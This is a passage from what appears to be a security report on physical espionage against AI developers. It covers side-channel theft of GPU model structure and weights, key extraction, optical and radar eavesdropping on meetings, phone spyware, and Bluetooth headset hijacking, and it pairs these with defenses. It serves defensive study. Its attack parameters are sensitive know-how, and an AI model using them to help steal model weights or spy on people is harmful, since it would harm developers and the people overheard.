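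Horvath and colleagues' test from a distance avoided the problem by assuming that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights. Using an antenna 1 meter away and behind glass, they recorded the emissions of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, as it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They ran 4,000 different inputs 500 times each, for a total of 2 million recordings, and then ranked the 5,106 plausible values of the eighth weight. In three parts of the model's first layer, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They conclude that weights do leak at this distance, but that exploiting the leak is "not yet practical" and metal shielding would stop it.

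A neural network's structure leaks over much greater distances. At a security conference in 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented ModelSpy, an attack that recovers a network's complete structure, even through walls. According to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026), it works from up to six meters away with an antenna small enough to hide in a bag. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that the method identified the layer structure with 97.6 percent accuracy at best.

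The *Kraken* experiments suggest why a model's structure is easier to steal than its weights. The radio signal from the GPU's memory was much stronger than the signal from its processor clock. The memory signal shows which operation the chip is carrying out, which is enough to recognize a layer, but the team expected traces of individual weights to be in the weaker clock signal.

There is less evidence on data-center chips. *Energon* (2025) covers the Nvidia A40, a server GPU. The chip's power use over two minutes differed clearly between language models, depending on the number of layers and other settings, so a spy could tell known models apart. Servers normally report their own power use to management software, so an intruder with access to that software might not need a sensor.

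Emissions can also reveal words in a model's output. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, ran a Llama model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, with a probe against the underside of its circuit board. Just before a language model picks its next word, it condenses the conversation into a list of numbers, 2,048 in this case, and multiplies the list by a table covering its whole vocabulary. The multiplication took 22.5 milliseconds and gave off a recognizable signal. After training on about 85,000 recordings, the team's software correctly identified which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model had just produced 97.2 percent of the time.

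They also tried to reconstruct the 2,048 numbers themselves, which would let a spy identify words outside the training set. For these words, the top 100 candidates from a vocabulary of about 128,000 included the correct word in 67 percent of cases. They could also recover the gist of a user's prompt from the same numbers. The conditions favored the attack, since the processor ran at a fixed speed and the word always came second in a two-word reply.

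Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the earlier attacks and found that they depend heavily on the hardware and rest on very different assumptions about what the attacker can do. The success rates below are therefore not directly comparable.

| Study and target | Sensor distance | Equipment | What the attacker had to know or control | What the attacker recovered | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
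| Van Eck: cathode-ray terminal | About 50 m; 10 m with a metal case | Television and cheap add-on | Screen timing, adjustable by hand | Text on the screen | Clear picture; no error rate given |
| Fernández and colleagues: HDMI monitor | Close to the cable | Software-defined radio, computer with a GPU | Screen resolution; sample recordings | Text on the screen | 65–70% of characters; 50% at a new resolution |
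| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA*: small GPUs | Beside the chip, heat sink off | Laboratory probe and oscilloscope | Network structure and inputs | Weights in two layers | Recovered the weights tested |
| Kurian and colleagues: Edge TPU | On the chip, heat sink off | Laboratory probe and motorized scanner | Ability to run other models on the chip | Layer settings, no weights | 99.91% |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*: small GPU | On the exposed chip | Laboratory probe and oscilloscope | Structure; free choice of inputs | 288 weights in one layer | All |
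| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*: RTX 4090 | 1 m, through glass | Software-defined radio | Structure, inputs and seven of every eight weights | Shortlists for single weights | Correct value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th of 5,106 |
| Xiao and colleagues: GPU | Up to 6 m, through walls | Antenna in a bag | No physical access to the machine | Layer structure | Up to 97.6% |
| Alhalawani and colleagues: Raspberry Pi 5 | Against the circuit board | Laboratory probe and oscilloscope | Identical device for training | Words the model produced | 97.2% among 50 words |

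### From the laboratory to the compute site

Most of the successful thefts of weights used a probe within centimeters of a chip with its heat sink removed. At a compute site, the chips sit under cooling equipment inside metal cases, behind locked doors. Anyone who could open a server and fit a probe could usually do something simpler, such as install an implant. A probe makes more sense if the developer encrypts the weights everywhere except inside the chip, because the chip's emissions may then be one of the few ways left to obtain them.

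From farther away, the spy needs more recordings, roughly in proportion to the loss in signal-to-noise ratio. Moving the *Kraken* antenna from 1 meter to 10 would weaken the signal by 20 dB in open space, so the 2 million recordings would become 200 million. Other chips also add noise. If a thousand of them reached the antenna as strongly as the target, they would raise the noise by 30 dB and multiply the number of recordings by another thousand. Van Eck's experiment with rooms full of terminals gives reason not to rely on this noise for protection, because an antenna hidden inside a rack would mostly pick up the nearest chip. The noise also hides structure less well, since chips working together on one training run tend to speed up and pause at the same moments.

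The spy also needs known and repeated inputs. At a site that serves customers, the spy can open an account and send the same prompt thousands of times, but usually can't tell which machine handles it or which other customers' prompts that machine is processing at the same time. During training, the inputs are secret and the weights change at every step, so the spy can't average repeated measurements of a fixed value.

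Even with perfect recordings, recovering a model with a trillion weights at the five minutes per weight in *BarraCUDA* would take nearly 10 million years on one graphics card. An attacker could divide the work among many cards, and faster methods will appear, but the estimate supports RAND's observation that many specialists consider this route infeasible for full weights. Theft is more plausible when a company adapts a public model by training a small set of added weights, because the thief needs only those. Stealing a developer's own frontier model would require recovering all of its weights.

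A network's structure is a better target, because a description of its layers is short and may itself be an algorithmic insight. The ModelSpy result applies most directly to a research office where a GPU machine stands against a corridor wall. But such attacks match signals to layers that the attacker already knows. Kurian and colleagues point out that methods trained on recordings in advance fail on settings missing from those recordings, and their own method searches only known types of layer. A spy could learn the number and width of a secret model's layers, but a new type of layer, which a competitor would most want, might show up only as an unfamiliar pattern.

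### Encryption keys

Most of these obstacles are much smaller for an encryption key. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes, and the standard attack recovers one byte at a time by trying its 256 possible values, for a total of 8,192 guesses. Recovering a trillion weights with about 5,000 plausible values each would take about 5 quadrillion guesses.

A spy can also measure the same key many times. The most common encryption method works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a server that decrypts a one-terabyte file of weights under a single key uses that key more than 60 billion times. The spy needs to know the data that goes into the calculation or comes out of it. A tap on the network cable may already have captured the encrypted file, which would give the spy both the input data and the file to decrypt if the measurements reveal the key.

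A developer can make this harder by splitting the file into many parts, each with its own key, and by changing the keys often, so that the spy can't collect enough measurements of any one key. It can also decrypt the file on chips that use masking, which mixes random numbers into each step so that the chips' power use no longer follows the key. These measures involve only the few components that handle keys, so the developer can adopt them without shielding a whole hall of GPUs.

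## Laboratory experiments that recover speech without a microphone in the room

Voices make nearby objects such as windows, coffee cups and light bulbs vibrate slightly, and a spy who can measure that vibration from outside may be able to turn it back into speech. Researchers have tried this with lasers, cameras, telescopes, radar and optical fiber. In most of the successful experiments, the speech came from a loudspeaker that was either louder than a person or much closer to the vibrating object than people in a meeting would be.

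### How much a voice moves a surface

Engineers measure loudness in decibels above roughly the faintest sound a person can hear. Ordinary conversation is about 60 dB at a distance of one meter. A 75 dB sound has about 30 times as much power, and a 95 dB sound about 3,000 times as much. The level falls with distance, so in open air a voice that measures 60 dB at one meter measures about 66 dB at half a meter and 54 dB at two meters.

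At 60 dB the air pressure rises and falls by about 0.02 pascals, a five-millionth of atmospheric pressure. A pane of glass is heavy and hardly responds. If it could move freely, the distance it moved would be roughly

x = p / (m (2πf)²)

where p is the pressure in pascals, m is the mass of a square meter of glass in kilograms and f is the frequency in hertz. A pane 6 millimeters thick has a mass of about 15 kilograms per square meter, so a 500-hertz tone at 60 dB moves it about 0.14 nanometers, roughly the width of an atom. A 2,000-hertz tone moves it 16 times less. Real panes resonate at some frequencies and move more there, but in double glazing the outer pane usually moves less than a single pane would, because the sound has to cross the gap first.

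High frequencies, which carry the consonants, therefore disappear into the noise first. Cyber@BGU's *New Glowworm attack recovers audio from devices' power LEDs* (2021) puts consonants at 2,000 to 4,000 hertz. Without consonants, "fifty" and "sixty" sound much the same.

Light, loosely mounted objects move far more than windows, which is why so many of the experiments use lamps, cups and bags of chips. In *Lamphone*, Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues (2022) attached a motion sensor to a light bulb and played low tones at 60 and 70 dB from a few centimeters away. The bulb moved 17 to 55 thousandths of a millimeter, more than 100,000 times as far as the pane in the example.

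### Lasers on windows and cups

When a laser beam bounces off a moving surface, the movement slightly changes the frequency of the reflected light. A laser vibrometer measures this change and converts it into a record of the vibration. Engineers use vibrometers to test turbines and disk drives, and a spy can use one to record a surface's vibration and play it as sound.

Walker and Saxena (2022), in *Laser Meager Listener*, tested two commercial vibrometers costing about $28,000 and $47,000. They made the conditions as easy as they could, with the laser 3 meters from the target and at a right angle, a quiet room, and a single speaker half a meter away. The targets were a double-pane window and cups of water made of paper, plastic or Styrofoam. They paid people online to write down any words they could make out, and kept the answers of the 97 who passed an attention check.

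Listeners understood nothing from the window recordings when a loudspeaker played speech at 40 to 60 dB. Above 70 dB they understood fewer than one word in a thousand overall, although the best listener understood 4 percent. A man reading sentences aloud at normal loudness left no clear trace in the recordings from the cups or the window, although one listener understood 5 percent of the words from a Styrofoam cup.

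The laser did much better when a loudspeaker played loudly on the same table as the cup, because the table carried the vibration to the cup. With a Styrofoam cup and no glass in the way, listeners understood 18 percent of the words on average, and the best listener understood 65 percent. Through a glass barrier, they understood 15 percent on average and 44 percent at best with the better of the two vibrometers. A conference phone next to a cup of coffee would create similar conditions. Even when listeners couldn't follow the words, they could often tell whether the speaker was a man or a woman.

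The sound in the experiment was quieter than ordinary speech, which put the laser at a slight disadvantage. Walker and Saxena measured 40 to 60 dB beside the cup, where an ordinary voice half a meter away would be nearer 66 dB. Newer speech software might also get more out of the same recordings. But a real spy would be much farther away than 3 meters and would have to cope with traffic, wind and several people talking. Walker and Saxena concluded that the method is much harder than earlier work had suggested, though they excluded intelligence services from that conclusion because they can afford better equipment.

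Claims of longer ranges come without published tests. FCDO Services' *Listening with lasers* (2024), a notice from a British government agency that protects buildings against technical espionage, says an invisible laser can pick up conversations from up to 500 meters away. Walker and Saxena found the same range advertised for a device sold by the Ukrainian firm Argo-A Security. The British agency may know of operations at that distance, or it may be repeating the manufacturers' figure. According to Truthdig's *Laser Eavesdropping on Publishers of Leaks*, Argo-A charges $17,000 to $40,000 and says it sells only to police and government agencies. A retailer of spy equipment told the BBC that a laser "wouldn't be my first choice".

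FCDO Services recommends heavy blinds or curtains, offices that other buildings do not overlook, and clear desks, so that a laser has fewer objects to aim at. Walker and Saxena suggested sound-absorbing materials and a white-noise generator in the room but didn't test either. A light sensor can also detect this method because it shines a beam into the room, but can't detect the camera and telescope methods that follow.

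### Filming objects as they vibrate

Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014), in *The Visual Microphone*, recovered sound from silent high-speed video by tracking tiny changes in the image of an object as sound shook it. The objects included a bag of chips, aluminum foil, a glass of water and the leaves of a potted plant, according to MIT News. In one test, they filmed the bag from 15 feet (4.6 meters) away through soundproof glass (Pocket-lint, *Microsoft and MIT researchers recover speech from potato chip bag*, 2014). Soundproofing a window does not stop this method, because the camera needs only light.

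A camera that takes 2,200 pictures a second can capture frequencies up to 1,100 hertz, by Shannon's sampling theorem, which is about a third of the range of a traditional telephone line. Davis and colleagues also used ordinary consumer cameras, which record each picture row by row, so the rows of a single frame are recorded at slightly different times.

The quality of the recovered speech was fair, but the source was very loud. For six test sentences, Davis and colleagues placed a loudspeaker 5 centimeters from the bag, played the speech at 95 dB and filmed from about 2 meters away. Nassi and colleagues later used software to compare the recovered speech with the original and rate its intelligibility from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.68. When they recovered the same sentences from a light bulb, with the speech played at the same loudness, the average was 0.69.

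Computing time used to be another obstacle. An earlier version of *Lamphone* noted that the video method took hours to recover a few seconds of speech. *Local Visual Microphones* (Shabani, Samadfam and Sadeghi, 2018) made the processing 100 to 1,000 times faster, enough to keep up with the video. *Event2Audio* (2025) uses event cameras, whose pixels report only changes in brightness, and recovers speech at speeds ranging from a few minutes to real time. Its speech also came from a loudspeaker, and its targets were a chip bag and the loudspeaker's own membrane. Faster processing makes live listening possible, but the object still has to move enough for the camera to detect it.

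The defense is to close the curtains or keep light objects out of the camera's view.

### Lamps and indicator lights

A telescope with a light sensor can detect a bulb's vibrations, because the amount of light reaching the sensor changes slightly as the bulb moves. In *Lamphone*, a 2020 conference talk, Nassi reported recovering speech from a hanging bulb from a bridge 25 meters from the room, and Google's speech recognition could transcribe it. Walker and Saxena objected that the experiments had used only loud speech from a loudspeaker.

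In their own 2022 paper, Nassi and colleagues used a quieter source, a loudspeaker at 75 dB, a level they give as typical of a virtual meeting. They placed it 25 or 50 centimeters from the bulb of a desk lamp. The software removed power-supply flicker, reduced noise and boosted the weak high frequencies without machine learning. Even from 10 meters away, the strong part of the signal ended at about 400 hertz with the loudspeaker at 25 centimeters, and at 340 hertz with the loudspeaker at 50 centimeters.

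Nassi and colleagues rated the speech they recovered from 35 meters as fairly intelligible, based on a software score of 0.45 with the loudspeaker at 25 centimeters. At 50 centimeters the score fell to 0.36. The test sentence was "We will make America great again!", which is easy to recognize from a few syllables. Using essentially the same score, Walker and Saxena measured 0.91 for an ordinary microphone and 0.39 for their best laser recordings, in which listeners understood only 9 or 18 percent of the words, depending on the vibrometer. The two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a listener would miss most of an unfamiliar conversation.

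If a lamp stood two meters from someone speaking normally, the sound reaching it would be about 21 dB weaker than in the 75 dB test. Nassi and colleagues expect the method to improve, noting that researchers using phone motion sensors barely beat chance in 2014 but recognized isolated words with 99 percent accuracy in 2020. Bigger lenses and quieter electronics would help. But phone sensors sit in the same case as the loudspeaker, which shakes them directly, while a lamp across a room receives only the sound that travels through the air. To defend against the method, Nassi and colleagues recommend curtains, a different kind of lighting, a fence that keeps people farther away, or an inner room without windows.

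In *Glowworm Attack*, Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues found a leak that doesn't depend on vibration. In many devices, the power indicator light connects directly to the power line. When a loudspeaker plays speech, the current it draws varies with the sound, and so does the light's brightness, though too slightly for the eye to notice. About half the devices they analyzed leaked this way, including some USB hubs that were only supplying power to the speakers. With a telescope and a light sensor, they recovered speech from the lights on speakers, with good intelligibility at 15 meters and fair at 35. Some of the longer-range tests were through glass.

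The indicator light reveals only what the loudspeaker plays, so a spy outside an office could hear people who had joined a meeting by phone or video but nobody in the room. Cyber@BGU says most people face the window with their equipment's lights facing them, which hides the lights from outside. Users can also cover the light with opaque tape or turn the device around. Manufacturers can fix the problem by adding a capacitor that smooths changes in power.

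### Radar

Radar works through walls, which block the optical methods. It sends out radio waves a few millimeters long and measures how the reflected wave shifts as a surface moves. If the surface moves a hundredth of a millimeter toward the radar, the round trip shortens by half a percent of a 4-millimeter wave, which good electronics can detect. A laser's waves are thousands of times shorter, so the same movement shifts them thousands of times more. Radar therefore needs surfaces that move a lot, and the easiest to find are on or near a loudspeaker.

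Earlier researchers used Wi-Fi signals, whose waves are several centimeters long. According to Nassi and colleagues, the sound in two such experiments was as loud as 95 dB. One experiment recovered the sound of a piano, and the other classified words but did not reconstruct open conversation. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of radio-based attacks, describes how researchers have moved from Wi-Fi to millimeter-wave radar and increasingly use neural networks to supply the frequencies that the radar misses.

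*We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar! An End-to-End Eavesdropping System* (2025) uses this approach to reconstruct speech through a wall. The speech again came from a loudspeaker. According to *WaLi* (2025), an experiment that used pressure sensors in ventilation systems, several earlier radar systems could not produce fully intelligible speech because they captured too narrow a range of frequencies.

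A neural network can turn such a recording into clear speech. Like the network that read blurred characters from a leaked screen, it fills the gaps with plausible guesses, and the listener can't tell which words are guesses. This hardly matters for gossip, but the valuable part of a research meeting may be a number or a new technical term, which the network is likely to get wrong.

Radar passes through curtains but not through metal. Many modern windows have a thin metal coating to keep heat in, which also weakens radio waves. A spy in the next office, behind plasterboard, can listen in more easily than one across the street. Distance also protects a room, though Nassi and colleagues note that a better antenna can make up for some of it.

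*LidarPhone* (2020) used the laser range-finder on a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up speech from a computer speaker. That range-finder and the ventilation pressure sensors in *WaLi* are already inside the building, but a spy has to get the data out, usually by hacking into the device. To protect the ventilation sensors, *WaLi* suggests connecting them through a tube more than 1 meter long.

### Optical fiber as a vibration sensor

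A fiber-optic cable can also act as a row of vibration sensors. An instrument at one end sends laser pulses down the fiber, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter a little of the light back. The light's return time shows where it was scattered, and vibration at that point changes the returning light slightly. According to *A dual bistatic optical forward transceiver configuration* (2025), such systems cover fibers up to about 50 kilometers long and can locate a sound to within a few meters.

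Sound quality falls as the range increases. Light travels about 200,000 kilometers a second in glass, so an echo from the far end of a 50-kilometer fiber takes half a millisecond to return. If the instrument waits for each echo before sending the next pulse, it can send only 2,000 pulses a second, which limits it to frequencies below 1,000 hertz. A 5-kilometer fiber would allow ten times as many pulses.

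Getting the sound into the fiber is harder. In *Event-based Speckle Interrogation for High-Bandwidth Multi-point Optical Fiber Sensing* (2025), researchers laid a fiber on two plastic boxes and pointed a phone speaker at each from about 10 centimeters away. The boxes resonated and passed the vibration to the fiber, and the system could tell the two sounds apart. The paper suggests using better boxes or coils of fiber to pick up more sound, but a telecom cable in a ceiling duct would not normally have either.

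This doesn't rule out eavesdropping through installed cable. A spare coil of fiber above a thin ceiling might pick up more than a straight run inside a wall, and someone with access to a telecom room could attach the instrument far from the meeting. An office can cheaply reduce the risk by keeping coils out of meeting rooms and disconnecting fibers that nobody uses.

### Directional microphones and open windows

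A spy with a line of sight to a meeting can also try an ordinary directional microphone, which picks up sound from one direction and rejects much of the rest. But a voice that measures 60 dB at one meter drops to about 29 dB at 35 meters, well below the noise of most city streets. A closed double-glazed window typically removes roughly another 30 dB, which leaves the voice near the limit of human hearing even without street noise, so the microphone can't recover much of it.

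Opening the window restores most of that 30 dB, so an open window facing a quiet courtyard may help a spy more than an expensive laser. *SuperEar* (2025), which collects sound from phone calls outdoors, also notes that radar and optical methods usually need an object that stays in view, which makes them hard to use on people walking around.

### What would work on an office meeting

The table compares the experiments with the clearest test conditions. The software scores run from 0 to 1 and aren't percentages of words understood.

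| Target and study | Distance to sensor | Source of the speech | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-pane window, laser (Walker and Saxena) | 3 m | Loudspeaker above 70 dB | Listeners understood under 0.1% of words |
| Styrofoam cup, laser (Walker and Saxena) | 3 m | Live voice, 40–60 dB, 0.5 m from the cup | Listeners understood 0.6% of words |
| Styrofoam cup behind glass, laser (Walker and Saxena) | 3 m | Loudspeaker above 70 dB on the same table | Listeners understood up to 15% of words on average |
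| Chip bag, video (Davis and colleagues) | About 2 m | Loudspeaker at 95 dB, 5 cm from the bag | Software score 0.68 |
| Desk lamp, telescope (*Lamphone*, 2022) | 35 m | Loudspeaker at 75 dB, 25 cm from the bulb | Software score 0.45 |
| Indicator light, telescope (*Glowworm Attack*) | 35 m | The loudspeaker's own power use | Rated "fair" |

The indicator-light result is the most likely to carry over to a real office, as long as the light is visible from outside, because the method doesn't depend on sound reaching an object and the light passes through window glass. Aiming a laser at a cup beside a conference phone might also work for a spy with good equipment and a clear view of the table. Both methods mainly expose the speech of people who have dialed in. If those in the room use headsets, there is no loudspeaker to exploit, though headsets may be awkward in a large meeting.

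An ordinary conversation around a table behind closed double glazing is much harder to recover. Walker and Saxena tested a live voice at a measured conversational level and recovered almost nothing from 3 meters. The experiments with the chip bag, the hanging bulb and the fiber on plastic boxes show that speech can be recovered under arranged conditions. An intelligence service may do better with equipment that nobody has described in public, so a company that expects a state to target it still has good reason to hold its most sensitive meetings in an inner room.

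Curtains are worth having for an AI developer even if no one ever aims a laser at the building. Anyone who can see a coffee cup clearly enough to aim a laser at it can also photograph the whiteboard behind it, with cheaper equipment and much more reliable results.

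## Field evidence on phones, speakers and conference equipment used as microphones

People usually carry phones into meetings, and each phone has a microphone, a battery that its owner charges every night and an internet connection that works almost everywhere. A spy who takes over a phone remotely doesn't need to enter the building to hide or retrieve a recorder. The phone could also transcribe speech, so it would have very little data to send.

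A phone is a less predictable microphone than a bug in a wall, because it may be at the bottom of a bag and it leaves the room when its owner does. But it also goes to places where a company can't sweep for bugs.

Turning on a phone's microphone normally takes software on the phone itself. A fake cell tower collects the identities of nearby phones and sometimes their traffic, but it intercepts only what the phones send.

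### Spyware on phones

Several companies sell such software to governments. One product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. It can secretly turn on a phone's microphone and camera, according to *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist*, a report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. It can also do anything the owner can do with the phone, including reading encrypted messages. A zero-click attack installs the spyware without the owner tapping anything or seeing any sign of it.

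*Espionage Against the European Parliament* (Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues, 2026) uses phone records to show that Pegasus spyware infected the iPhone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and member of the European Parliament who in 2022 and 2023 sat on its committee investigating Pegasus. At 10:16 on October 21, 2022, the phone looked up an email address through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. Two minutes later, a Pegasus process used mobile data. The spyware was active again for nearly 22 hours on March 6 and 7, 2023.

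The same email address had appeared in attacks on Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists in Europe. Scott-Railton and colleagues believe that each such address belonged to a single NSO customer, so they think one customer was behind both operations. They don't name a government, and they found no indication that the customer was the Greek government.

The published evidence shows that Pegasus ran and used data on Kouloglou's phone, but not whether anyone turned on the microphone. On the day of the first infection, he was in the hospital for surgery, and a journalist who investigates spyware visited him. Pegasus could have recorded their conversation and what the medical staff said. Most of the committee's discussion of its draft report took place by text message and email at the time, so the spy may have had little need for audio. A spy who does want audio can also use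 the messages to learn when a meeting will take place.

The Serbian digital-rights group SHARE Foundation reports in *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) that attackers targeted at least 14 people in Serbia in 2026. Twelve had received a warning from Apple, and Citizen Lab confirmed Pegasus on one of those phones. For the other 11, the warning is the only evidence. Apple sends these warnings when it is highly confident that someone has targeted a user, but a warning doesn't prove that the attack succeeded. SHARE Foundation advises treating all 11 phones as infected, which is sensible for their owners but would inflate a count of infections.

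The remaining two phones contained a new version of NoviSpy, spyware that someone has to install with the phone in hand. Police had confiscated one of the phones while questioning its owner. Investigators found NoviSpy on the other after a television station disclosed private messages from it. If the spyware was the source, the broadcast is rare direct evidence of what a spy took from a phone, in this case text. An AI company's employee who hands over a phone at a border gives officials the same opportunity to install spyware.

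Pegasus had also infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, according to Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026).

Forensic examiners can miss an infection. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, that someone had targeted him with Graphite, spyware made by Paragon. WhatsApp had counted 90 targets in all. Citizen Lab could not confirm an infection on Cancellato's Android phone (*Graphite Caught*). In March 2026 Italian prosecutors said they had independently confirmed that he and two immigration activists were hacked at the same time in late 2024 (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida 2026, *Italian activists and journalist targeted by spyware in 2024, prosecutors confirm*).

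Examiners had more success with the iPhones of two other journalists in Europe. Both phones' logs showed contact with the same Graphite server, according to SecurityWeek's *Paragon ‘Graphite’ Spyware Linked to Zero-Click Hacks on Newest iPhones*. Until shortly before then, Paragon could break into iPhones running current software, so keeping a phone up to date would not have been enough to protect it.

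Citizen Lab traced infections with Candiru, another commercial spyware product, at the broadcaster Al Jazeera to targeted advertisements that needed no click, according to eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026). *UltraMob* (2026), by the Italian association Osservatorio Nessuno, describes Android and iPhone spyware spread through a phishing campaign that used some web addresses containing the names of phone companies such as Vodafone. The iPhone version was still on Apple's App Store when the researchers found it, so a company can't rely on limiting staff to apps from the official store.

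The confirmed victims in these cases were journalists, activists, students, a politician and a rector. None is known to have worked for an AI developer. This partly reflects who asks groups like Citizen Lab and SHARE Foundation for help, and a company that finds spyware on an executive's phone has good reasons not to disclose it. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told CyberScoop he suspects that some parliamentarians attend high-level meetings without knowing their phone has become "a spy in their pocket". The same could be true of AI executives, since governments that buy spyware to follow politicians can also use it on researchers.

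Recordings may reach people outside the government that ordered them. Polish law requires the users of a system for classified information to have exclusive control of that information. According to a campaigner quoted by Rozen, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, Polish prosecutors have charged the people responsible for checking the security of Pegasus with failing to do so.

### Smart speakers that wake by mistake

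A microphone can also record a conversation without anyone attacking the device. Smart speakers listen constantly for a wake word such as "Alexa". When they detect one, correctly or by mistake, they can record the sound around them and send it to the manufacturer's servers.

Mon(IoT)r Lab's *When Speakers Are All Ears* measured how often smart speakers woke without hearing their wake word. Researchers played 134 hours of television from 12 shows near a group of speakers that included an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke and four Amazon Echo Dots. They did this twice, and tested speakers in both the United States and Britain. The researchers filmed the speakers to catch the lights that come on when one wakes, and also recorded the network traffic between the speakers and the internet.

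According to the full paper, *When Speakers Are All Ears*, the speakers in some cases activated by mistake 0.95 times an hour, or 1.43 times for every 10,000 words. Across all the shows, the worst devices did so about 0.4 times an hour. On some devices, a tenth of the mistaken activations lasted at least 10 seconds.

Even with 0.95 activations an hour lasting 10 seconds each, a speaker would record about a quarter of one percent of a meeting. A spy could not choose which part. When the researchers replayed the same audio up to 12 times, most of the mistaken activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs. The recordings go to the manufacturer, so the spy would have to get them from its servers or from the customer's account.

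The tested speakers are several generations old, and television dialogue differs from technical discussion, so the rates for a modern speaker in an AI company's office could be higher or lower. They would have to be far higher for accidental recording to become a serious source of research leaks. A better reason to keep smart speakers out of meeting rooms is that each one is an always-powered microphone with an internet connection, and an attacker may find a way to control it.

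### Wireless headsets

WhisperPair, an attack disclosed in January 2026, takes over the microphone in a headset. It exploits Fast Pair, a Google system for connecting Bluetooth headphones to a phone with one tap. A headset should accept an unknown phone or computer only after its owner has put it into pairing mode, for instance by pressing a button. But the headset's own software has to check this, and Duttagupta, Wyns and colleagues found in *One Tap to Hijack Them All* that many manufacturers had left out the check or got it wrong.

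Researchers used a Raspberry Pi 4 to test 25 headphones, earbuds and speakers from 16 manufacturers. They hijacked 17 (68 percent) and could use the microphone on every hijacked device that had one. The median hijack took about 10 seconds. They tested from 14 meters away, the full length of the hall, and moving closer made no difference, so the maximum range may be longer. iPhone users with one of these headsets are just as exposed as Android users, because the fault is in the headset.

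The attack works only if the headset is switched on and within Bluetooth range, which in an office could mean the next room or the floor below. Headsets that can connect to only one device dropped the owner's phone, and the owner would notice if a call or music stopped. Duttagupta and colleagues point out that an attacker can connect in short bursts, and that the headset often reconnects to the owner's phone so quickly that the interruption looks like an ordinary Bluetooth fault. These short connections would capture fragments of conversation.

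Four of the models also let an attacker register the headset to their Google account and track its location. In one test, the victim's iPhone took about 48 hours to show a warning, which identified the victim's own earbuds as the tracker. A spy could use the location data to learn which building a researcher visits or whom they meet.

Price was a poor guide to security. Sony's top headphones failed every test of the attack, while HP's Poly VFree 60 earbuds, which cost less than half as much, resisted it, as did the Jabra Speak2 55 UC speakerphone. Google rated the flaws as critical and has changed the tests that accessories must pass before sale, which helps with new products. Vulnerable headsets already sold stay vulnerable until the manufacturer issues a fix and the owner installs it.

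WhisperPair is a demonstrated flaw, but no spy is publicly known to have used it against a real target. Investigators have, however, found Pegasus and Graphite on victims' phones.

### Equipment in the meeting room

A meeting room may contain a speakerphone, a camera, a smart television and a touch panel that controls them all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list compromising such devices as a way to steal algorithmic insights, because an attacker who controls one can observe a discussion without stealing any files. Unlike a phone, a wall panel stays in the room and can pick up every meeting held there.

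In 2018, security researchers disclosed flaws in Crestron control systems and touch panels, which were common in hotels and conference rooms. An attacker might have been able to use the flaws to turn the devices into covert monitors. The security-camera company Verkada was actually broken into, and in March 2021 it reported that attackers had accessed video and images from some of its customers. Other accounts of the break-in describe a much larger number of cameras.

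The Verkada attackers broke into one supplier and gained access to cameras in many customers' buildings. An AI developer whose cameras send video to an outside company therefore depends on that company's security as well as its own.

Meeting software that stores recordings or transcripts creates a similar problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that chat logs and shared documents accumulate research details and may be less well protected than the main copy. Transcripts are another such copy, and they are searchable. A thief who gets into a transcript archive can read months of past meetings, whereas a bug picks up only what people say after it is planted.

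### Phones, lockers and wires

| Defense | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-managed, updated phones | Attacks through flaws that the phone's maker has already fixed | Attacks through unknown flaws; anything on a personal phone | Low |
| Lockers outside the room | Recording in the room by any phone left in a locker | Recording by watches, earbuds and laptops that people keep with them | Some minutes per meeting; staff are hard to reach |
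| Physical microphone switches | Recording by spyware, if the switch cuts the circuit | Recording when someone forgets to use the switch | Low, but few phones have one |
| Wired headsets and speakerphones | Bluetooth hijacking | Spyware on the computer they plug into | Low |

Updating his phone would probably have helped Kouloglou. In March 2023 it was still running iOS 15.5, although Apple had probably fixed part of the flaw in iOS 16.1, released the previous October. A company that manages its employees' phones can force such updates.

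An AI developer can't rely on warnings to catch infections that software updates fail to prevent. Apple's first warning to Kouloglou was dated more than four months after the first infection, and he doesn't remember receiving any of them. SHARE Foundation recommends that people at high risk also turn on Lockdown Mode on iPhones or Advanced Protection on newer Android phones. Lockdown Mode switches off some features that attackers exploit, which makes the phone less convenient.

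RAND's benchmarks for protecting insights, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. At ISL2, the company manages every phone that accesses research systems. At ISL3, personal devices may not connect to those systems, and technicians periodically inspect the most sensitive equipment, sometimes taking it apart to look for hidden radios. These rules do not keep personal phones out of meeting rooms, where a phone can record conversations even if it has never connected to the company's network.

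Phone lockers close that gap even if nobody knows which phones are infected. Proposals for SL5, the level of security meant to withstand OC5 attackers, would also ban microphones from the most sensitive spaces. Lockers work only if executives use them too, and a company would have to accommodate people who depend on a phone for a hearing aid or a glucose monitor. It also needs a rule for laptops, which have microphones and which people often bring to present their work. A shared computer that stays in the room would solve this, as long as somebody keeps it updated and disconnects its microphone.

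Phone lockers are better placed at the entrance to the floor than outside the meeting room. An infected phone can report its location, so a spy who saw ten phones outside the same door every Tuesday would learn where and when the important meeting takes place. Lockers at the floor entrance reveal less, and they also keep phones away from conversations that continue in the corridor.

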